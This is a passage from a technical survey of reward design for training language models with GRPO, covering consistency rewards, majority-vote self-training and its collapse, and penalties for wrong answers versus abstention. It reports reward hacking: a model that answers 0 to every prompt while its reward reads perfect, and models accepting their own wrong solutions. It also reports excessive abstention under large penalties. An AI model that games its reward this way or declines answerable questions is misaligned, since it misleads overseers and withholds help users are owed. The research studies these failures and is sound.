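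Gao and colleagues tested this mainly on rewards for variety. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers in opinion surveys, with two samples per question. Under GRPO, the model converged on the most common answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08.

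For agreement rewards, GRPO's distortion gives some protection. By the same algebra, the threshold for w in permutation-aware GRPO, which uses 16 rollouts in pairs, rises from 0.5 to 15/14 (about 1.07), just above the default weight of 1. Switching to an estimator that gives the agreement term its full weight would bring the threshold back to 0.5.

The next table shows how little room that leaves. It gives the advantages in a group with one right answer and 15 wrong ones, ignoring the length and format terms.

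| Weight w | The right answer | Its wrong partner | The other 14 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | +2.83 | −2.83 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 2 | −1.54 | −3.44 | +0.36 |

At the default weight, the only right answer gets the same push as 14 wrong answers that agree with each other. At a weight of 2, training makes the right answer less likely.

Questions with four options use five orderings and 40 rollouts, and a rollout counts as consistent if it matches the most common choice. With a consistency weight of w = 1, a right answer in the minority earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer that matches the most common choice earns −1 + 1 = 0, so their advantages are equal. If all 40 answers are wrong but not all the same, training favours the most common error, however small the weight.

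### What permutation-aware GRPO achieved

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report good results. These are unweighted averages of their scores for Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement across orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 43.6% |
| GRPO | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| GRPO with the agreement reward | 65.9% | 76.0% |
| GRPO with pooled normalization | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Both (permutation-aware GRPO) | 68.7% | 78.3% |

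Most of the gain in agreement came from ordinary GRPO on reordered questions. The agreement reward on its own raised agreement by one point and did not improve accuracy.

*Pooled normalization* compares each rollout with rollouts from all the orderings of its question. If the model is right in all eight attempts in one order and wrong in all eight in the other, ordinary GRPO gives no learning signal for either group. Pooling them gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. This favours the right answer in both orders without rewarding agreement itself.

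On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, about five of the 5.8 points of extra agreement were on wrong answers. Agreement between the two orders rose from 76.9% with GRPO to 82.7% with the full method, but the share of pairs right in both orders rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%.

Changing the weight had little effect on average accuracy, which was 68.4% with w = 0.5 and 67.9% with w = 2, so the trap at high weights did not make accuracy collapse. The training data probably explains this. Zheng and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently when they changed the order, which removed most of its fixed mistakes before training. A designer who uses the same reward on unfiltered questions loses that protection.

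### Rewording the question

Experiments with reworded questions also suggest that most of the benefit comes from rewarding correctness. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on yes/no questions about how people or things are ordered. They held out for testing the questions about positions in a line, such as whether Amy is in front of Dan. Each training question appeared in four equivalent versions. A correct answer received a reward of 1. Any answer, correct or not, could also receive a bonus, weighted at 0.5, if it agreed with the answers to the other versions more than the model's overall balance of yes and no would predict.

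On relations it had not seen in training, the model's average accuracy rose from 61% to 86%, and its agreement across wordings from 60% to 84%. The bonus probably contributed little, because GRPO normalized the rewards separately for each version. If the bonus depends only on a rollout's yes-or-no answer, all right answers to one version earn the same reward, and so do all wrong ones. Normalization then produces the same advantages as a reward for correctness alone, as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones.

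A bonus for agreement on the correct answer can disappear in the same way. If every right answer in a group earns 1.5 instead of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the extra 0.5. The bonus has to vary among the right answers in a group. Testing each rollout separately, as ACRE does, can produce that variation. So can pooling several wordings of a question in one group, because some wordings produce more stable answers than others.

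Rewarding similar text is less safe. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) scores each response by how many words and short phrases it shares with responses to paraphrases of the same question. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937" share four of their five words, so disagreeing about the year lowers the score only slightly. When a reference answer exists, the method adds an accuracy term in a weighted sum, but the similarity term still rewards a repeated error.

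Agreement can also be the goal itself. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models to give the same job and investment recommendations whatever gender the prompt mentions. This can remove an unfair difference, but a model that gave everyone equally bad advice would also earn the stability reward.

### Holding an answer under challenge

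In conversation, a model can abandon a right answer under pressure or keep a wrong one, and fixing one fault can worsen the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that studies of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, mostly count abandoned right answers. It also counts wrong answers that the model corrects, and finds that a challenge with no new information can prompt corrections if the model is allowed to reason before replying. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. The reply length each experiment allowed may partly explain why the results differ.

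The table compares three stability terms, each added to a reward of 1 for a right final answer.

| First and final answer | Bonus for any unchanged answer | Bonus only for keeping a right answer | Penalty only for dropping a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 + w | 1 + w | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 0 | −w |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | w | 0 | 0 |

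Suppose the first answer to a hard question is right 20% of the time. Reconsidering always loses a right answer but fixes a wrong one half the time, so the final answer is then right 40% of the time. With w = 0.5, the bonus for any unchanged answer gives an average reward of 0.7 for holding firm and 0.4 for reconsidering, so training favours holding firm. The bonus for keeping a right answer gives 0.3 and 0.4, and the penalty for dropping one gives 0.2 and 0.3, so both favour reconsidering by 0.1.

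The bonus and the penalty have different effects when training also covers the first answer. Under the penalty, a right first answer can only lose reward later, while a wrong one that the model then corrects earns the full reward of 1. The model could therefore answer carelessly at first without losing reward, unless the designer also rewards the first answer. The bonus avoids this problem because it rewards the model for keeping a right answer.

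*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) rewards correction directly. The model questions its own solution and tries again. The reward combines correctness with a bonus for fixing an error and a penalty for incoherent reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 0.2 to 2.7 points depending on the model, which is weak evidence that the bonus and penalty help.

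The choice of examples can matter as much as the reward. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards a factually correct final answer and progress along the way, but in all its examples of users challenging an earlier answer, the earlier answer is right. A model could therefore end every one of those examples with a right answer by ignoring the objection. If the earlier answer were wrong in half the examples, ignoring objections would fail half the time.

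## Training on agreement when there is no reference answer

Without a reference answer, a designer can't restrict a consistency reward to correct answers, as the previous section recommends. One alternative is a *majority-vote reward*, which rewards agreement alone by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. Early in training, this often works almost as well as using true labels, but it also rewards any mistake the model makes more often than it gives the correct answer.

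### How a vote becomes a reward

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each rollout with that answer earns 1, and every other rollout earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model as usual.

Zuo and colleagues introduced this reward in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the unlabelled questions it is about to be tested on. In its best-known result, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2% (cited in Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*). Also in 2025, Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward in a method called SRT and analysed how models exploit it.

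The method assumes that correct answers will match and wrong answers will vary, but some questions have a popular wrong answer. For example, if each cut takes three minutes, sawing a log into five pieces takes 12 minutes because it needs only four cuts. Many people instead multiply five by three and answer 15.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
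|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| 12 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1 | +1.29 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.77 |

The vote pushes the model towards 15 and away from 12. A formula in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this continues. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, the best policy for one round of voting gives that answer a probability of

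p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the probability of the wrong answer, 15, rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds, while the probability of the correct answer, 12, falls from 37.5% to 25%, 15% and 8%. By then, half of all groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. Real training takes one partial step per round, so it moves more slowly in the same direction. Once all eight rollouts give 15, they all receive full reward for a wrong answer, and GRPO has no signal to correct it.

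The TTRL paper points out that when the majority vote picks a wrong answer, every other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which it calls a "lucky hit". If the right answer is 12, and two of eight rollouts say 15, one says 12 and the other five give five different wrong answers, then five of the eight rewards are correct. But the two rollouts that say 15 get an advantage of +1.73, and the one that says 12 gets −0.58, so the update still favours 15.

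### What the collapse proofs establish

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a prompt converges to 1, which is reward hacking if that answer is wrong. In a similar theorem by He et al., the policy ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises at every step.

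The first assumption needs large groups. If a wrong answer has a 60% probability and the right one 40%, a majority vote over eight samples picks the right one about 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. The second assumption is also a little too weak, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1. The larger limitation is that both results cover training on a single prompt, while real training updates one set of parameters with many prompts at once.

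Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by rewarding how a rollout reaches its answer. Their method, CoVo, stops at each step of the reasoning and measures how likely the model finds each of the group's final answers at that point. It then computes two quantities:

- *consistency*: the share of steps at which the rollout's own final answer is the likeliest
- *volatility*: how far through the reasoning a rival answer was last the likeliest, as a fraction of the whole

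On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. On MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. The simple version of the reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all rollouts with the same final answer. The preferred version represents each rollout as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, and the reward is the length of the average vector. A separate bonus encourages exploration.

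In the preferred version, the length of a single arrow doesn't depend on its angle, so volatility has no effect on the reward when only one rollout gives a particular answer, or when all the rollouts that give it are equally volatile. More importantly, a model with a firm misconception can favor the wrong answer from the first step, which gives it high consistency and low volatility.

CoVo's gains over plain voting were also small. On MATH-500, it scored 68.2% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 78.4% with the 7-billion-parameter version, while TTRL scored 67.8% and 78.2%. Those leads are two problems and one problem out of 500. The better argument for CoVo is that its reward stayed accurate for longer during training.

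### What goes wrong in long runs

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model's working reached the correct 68.4 grams on a question about preparing a sucrose solution, and the correct formula on a question about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases the model then gave 0 as its final answer, in the box that the program reads. All the rollouts gave this same answer, so the reward was 1.0.

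The vote compares only answers to the same prompt, so a model that answers 0 to every prompt gets the maximum reward. A designer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going perfectly.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved durably with majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward rose. The base version of the same Llama model did improve with majority voting when, before reinforcement learning, it was trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning examples. Examples with only final solutions did not have this effect, even after the same mathematical pretraining.

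Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without such an obvious collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems. Agreement rose much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from true labels, and it soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy rose too, but levelled off around step 125, once agreement had peaked. This would be expected with GRPO, since unanimous groups have no effect on training. TTRL raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. The 62.7% overstates what labels can teach, because the model was tested on the same problems it trained on and could memorize their answers.

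He et al. studied these failures most systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on true labels. Early in training, voting matched or beat true labels on three competition benchmarks, but later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty for drifting from the original model. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and a run with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

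Voting is one of several *intrinsic rewards*, which come entirely from the model's own outputs. Besides voting, He and colleagues tested four rewards based on token probabilities, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers it. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, degraded most slowly.

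They argue that all these rewards *sharpen* the model, that is, strengthen the preferences it already has. To test this, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an uncertainty-based reward. On 22 of them, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The evidence for sharpening is good, but the experiments don't show that collapse is inevitable. Voting rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout the training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That model might have collapsed later, but the result shows that the starting model matters as much as the reward.

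### Small datasets and the collapse step

He and colleagues found that voting was stable in one setting, when the dataset was small. In runs of 600 steps on random subsets of their data, none with 32 or 128 problems collapsed, while every run with 512 or more did. Training directly on the 40 problems of a competition test was also stable, and improved accuracy on a second competition as well. They suggest that a small dataset changes how the model handles those problems without changing its general behaviour. Unanimity may also contribute, because once the model answers each of the 32 problems the same way every time, further steps have little effect.

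In one experiment, a model trained on 32 problems chosen because the most common of 64 answers was wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on two other competitions had improved. The model apparently learned something useful from these problems, such as how to lay out a solution, even though it learned the wrong answers to them.

He and colleagues recommend test-time training as a safe use of voting, in the sense that the model's general ability doesn't collapse. But the model could improve on average and still give the same wrong answer every time to the training questions it got wrong before. In test-time training, the training questions are the ones the user wants answered.

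They also propose using the timing of collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true labels. The *model collapse step* is the step at which the accuracy of the voting reward falls below 1%. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring this used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it was meant to predict.

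He and colleagues say the measure needs no true labels, but its definition includes the accuracy of the reward, which can't be calculated without knowing which answers are right, at least for a labelled sample. Seven models are also too few to establish how well the measure works in general, particularly since models from the same family tend to behave alike. The measure is best treated as a low-effort way to compare starting models when some labels are available.

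### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues give the best defence of majority voting. They argue that a training step adds up the updates from all the prompts in a batch, so the other updates can outweigh the one from a wrong vote. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that prompt.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. To a first approximation, the batch's combined update still made the model more likely to be right on 82% of those prompts. In the example of the log, the vote pushes the model towards 15, but training on the other prompts may make it count more carefully, which favours 12.

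This works only if the errors don't all push in the same direction. Let B be the number of prompts in the batch, and let ε be the share with a wrong majority. Let ρ_g measure how far the updates from true labels point the same way on different prompts, and ρ_e how far the errors do. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. If the error on a prompt is about as large as its true update, then a formula from Wilson and colleagues simplifies to

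R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where R is the size of the sideways error in the whole update, relative to the true update. Here is R when 30% of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value they measured on prompts with a right majority.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
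| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors cancel as the batch grows, however many there are, but errors with a shared direction never do. In the actual training batch, ρ_e was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. On all five models tested, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error.

A label-flipping test separates the effect of how many rewards are wrong from the effect of which ones are wrong. Wilson and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of the true rewards, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the update from the true rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Sampling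 error can take the estimates slightly above 1.

| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors only shrink the update, as with the random verifier errors discussed earlier, but the same number of errors with a common pattern can reverse its direction. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses and had a cosine of 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones.

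This may also explain the model that answered 0 to everything. Rewarding 0 on one prompt makes 0 more likely on others, so the error accumulates across prompts. A misconception that affects a whole class of problems, such as counting pieces instead of cuts, would accumulate in the same way.

### The gap that remains

Voting worked less well as a reward than true labels, even though it pointed in the right direction at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH-500. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

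| Measure | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 | +26.2 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples | +2.6 | +9.9 |

Training on majority votes achieved about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training with true labels did, but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. The majority answer was right on 77.2% of problems after voting and 84.5% after training with true labels. Most of the benefit of voting therefore came from making single answers match the majority answer the model would have produced anyway. This saves sampling 64 answers but adds much less to what the model can solve.

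On 66 hard test problems, the majority answer was wrong at the start. By step 20 it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance would produce. The model had not trained on those problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

Confident errors nevertheless became more common during training with voting. At the start, the share of rollouts that matched the majority vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points when the model was trained on the vote, but stayed at 9 or 10 when it was trained on true labels. Voting therefore put more probability on wrong majority answers, as the single-prompt theory predicts, even while average accuracy rose.

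The two accounts of voting conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 20 steps, well within the period when He and colleagues also found voting as good as true labels. Over nine of those steps, the errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap with true labels, so something besides random error was responsible. Voting probably works well at first because most errors are specific to one prompt, and fails later if the model finds an error that works on many prompts.

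Another reason for caution is that the training runs used a Qwen model, and other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were replaced by the model's own most common mistake, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%.

### When exploration prevents collapse

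A designer can also try to stop the majority from taking over by rewarding variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong such a reward has to be. They model the probabilities of the possible answers to one problem and find three outcomes:

- If the exploration term is weak, the model always collapses onto one answer.
- If it is strong, the probability always stays spread over many answers.
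- In between, the outcome depends on how concentrated the answers were at the start.

In a simple case, each answer's reward is its current probability, and a pull of strength c draws all n answers towards equal probability. The lower boundary for c is then 1/n and the upper one is n/(4(n − 1)). With ten answers, these are 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer starts with a probability of 30% and the others are equal, preventing collapse takes a c above 0.23. Once the leading answer has half the probability, c has to exceed the upper boundary, so collapse is easier to prevent early. The boundaries depend on the reward, and they rise to 0.36 and 0.77 with a majority vote over 16 rollouts and no division by the standard deviation.

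Another option is a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang find that with G rollouts in a group, the bonus's coefficient must be above 1/log(G − 1) if the designer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO's normalization. For example, suppose the bonus is c × −log(the answer's share of the group), and 15 answers in a group are identical while one differs. The differing answer gets c × log 15 more bonus than the others but misses the reward of 1, so its total is higher when c is above 1/log 15, or 0.37. If the designer adds the bonus after normalization, the coefficient has to be two to three times as large, because normalization has already enlarged the differences between the voting rewards. Raising the sampling temperature changes how quickly the model collapses but does not prevent the collapse.

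An exploration bonus that treats all answers alike doesn't distinguish a rare right answer from a rare wrong one, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't make it overtake a wrong majority. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with the bonus applied before normalization, it prevented collapse. Compared with plain TTRL, the model was more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to get it right on a single attempt. The bonus is therefore useful mainly when a verifier or some other method will later choose among the answers.

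### What the safeguards can detect

The simplest safeguard is an **agreement threshold**, which skips prompts where too few rollouts share the leading answer and so removes votes decided by one or two rollouts. It can't detect a popular misconception, so it keeps the model's most confident errors along with its most confident right answers. A fixed threshold also filters out less as training raises agreement on every prompt, and a model that always answers 0 would pass any threshold.

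Yang and colleagues do the reverse and reduce the weight of prompts with very few distinct answers, meaning three or fewer among 32 rollouts. This slows the loss of variety, but it multiplies all the advantages for a prompt by the same positive number, so a wrong majority still gains probability. It also slows learning where the rollouts agree on the right answer.

**Watching for vanishing minority answers** addresses a different problem, the loss of right answers from the samples. Hwang and Hwang cite a method by Lin and colleagues that intervenes before right answers disappear, since even a perfect verifier can't select an answer that is no longer there. But a falling minority answer may be either a right answer being displaced by a misconception or a mistake that the model is correctly abandoning, and the two look the same without labels. Monitoring also can't help if the right answer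 never appeared in the samples.

A small set of labelled prompts, kept out of training, can detect a general collapse in accuracy. With 200 prompts and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a fall of 10 points would stand out but a fall of 3 would not. Such a set would have caught the model that answered 0 to everything. It is much less useful for detecting narrow errors, since a misconception that affects 1% of questions would appear in only about two of the 200. It also can't show which unlabelled prompts have a wrong majority answer.

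**External checks** are the only safeguard here that can reject a unanimous wrong answer on a particular prompt. The result of running code or checking a proof doesn't depend on how many rollouts agree. However, these checks cover only what the program tests. A calculator would show that 5 × 3 is 15, but not that the log needs four cuts.

Using the model itself as the checker is less reliable. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned much more from its own judgements than from an uncertainty-based reward. The accuracy of those judgements fell around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that it would accept, then recovered to above 50%. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tried, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Countdown also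 suits this method unusually well, because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic.

**Early stopping** can keep the initial gains and avoid the later collapse, but there is no standard number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 in He and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-3B after about 500 in Rahman and colleagues', and the most stable Qwen3 run at about 1,000. Agreement reaching its maximum is a warning sign that requires no labels, though the 32-problem runs reached it without collapsing. A designer can also count how often the same final answer appears on unrelated prompts, which would detect a model that always answers 0. Neither signal would detect a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question and repeats it each time that question is asked. Early stopping also doesn't help on prompts where the wrong answer had the majority from the start, because the vote rewards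 those errors from the first step.

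## Setting the price of a wrong answer and of saying I don't know

A correctness gate gives zero reward to every response that isn't correct, so a wrong guess gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. To reward them differently, the designer has to decide how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer. Designers usually do this with a three-way reward, which assigns separate values to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

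### From a threshold to a penalty

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A designer who wants the model to answer only above some threshold t therefore sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9, so one error cancels nine right answers.

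| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering, t = 0.5 | Average reward for answering, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Giving a reward of t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive as the penalty version, because the rewards are the same except for a shift and a rescaling. GRPO produces identical advantages for the two versions. Without its division by the standard deviation, the penalty version's advantages are 1/(1 − t) times as large, or ten times at t = 0.9, so rewarding abstention is less likely to destabilize training.

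### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

The best-known argument for such rewards is about tests rather than training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models keep making up facts partly because developers choose between models by accuracy. Like a 0/1 reward, accuracy favours guessing over abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

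A separate test for hallucination doesn't solve this, because a model that abstains more still loses points on all the other tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the argument, contrasts hallucination with the habit of opening too many replies with "Certainly". One dedicated test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests.

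Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question. When they told the models how the test would score errors, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it guessed when wrong answers carried no penalty. They also tried a simple safeguard on four frontier models, in which a model abstains if two of its answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

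Changing the score only helps if models respond to it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, none of them ever abstained, though they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On harder graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 21% at the highest penalty, up from 5% when the prompt mentioned no penalty. These models are older than most of those Kalai and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the difference. The results suggest that a designer should put the penalty in the training reward rather than rely on the prompt.

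### What happens when the reward has three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so t is 0.5. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used a judge model to decide whether answers were correct. For comparison, they also trained with a two-way reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B over four benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents.

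| Training | With documents: right / abstaining / wrong | From memory: right / abstaining / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1% | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7% | 36.7 / 0.0 / 63.3% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8% | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5% |

A useful check on any such result is the share of withheld answers that would have been right. When the model had documents, switching from the two-way to the three-way reward reduced right answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. About 21% of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, well below the 50% above which answering would have earned more reward than withholding. When the model answered from memory, the share was 12%.

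Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, using abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.3. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, an abstention reward of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. Each table cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

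| Abstention reward | Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 / 15.4 / 26.9 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | – | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 / 24.0 / 19.4 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | – | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 / 33.7 / 15.8 | – | – |

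The lack of abstentions in the first row for MedMCQA makes sense, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Further down, a reward of 0 left Qwen answering most questions, while Granite, which was right less than half the time before training, abstained on 78%. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in how many questions Granite answered is far too large to be chance.

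The best abstention reward depends on how much errors harm the user. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, which weights errors the same way as the reward they favour. If an error counts three times as much as a right answer (t = 0.75), the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 scores +3.1 and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

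### Larger penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. It keeps the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and varies the penalty for a wrong answer, with a separate training run for each value. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems each model usually declined.

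| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstaining | Wrong | Declined problems that were solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of errors but also removed 19 points of right answers. In every row the last column is below the threshold, so on average the model was right to decline at that penalty.

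On medical questions, where a small model either knows the fact or doesn't, abstention rose much faster as the penalty increased. With a penalty of 1, Qwen3-1.7B answered 54% of MedMCQA questions and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered 7% and got 87% of those right, and with a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions. Declining nearly everything is close to the best policy at a penalty of 10, because answering increases the expected reward only when accuracy is above about 91%, and none of the medical models reached that level even on the questions they chose to answer.

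A run on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 also ended in total abstention, but the size of the penalty doesn't explain it. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 per puzzle at a penalty of 20, whereas abstaining on everything earns 0. The likely cause is that, at the start of training, the model ran out of space on about 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones, and an unfinished response was penalized even more than a wrong answer. Abstaining was the best option at that point, and once a model always abstains, it has no right answers to learn from. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles also rose to 97% around step 80, but it fell back to about 10% by step 300.

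### How normalization causes abstention to collapse

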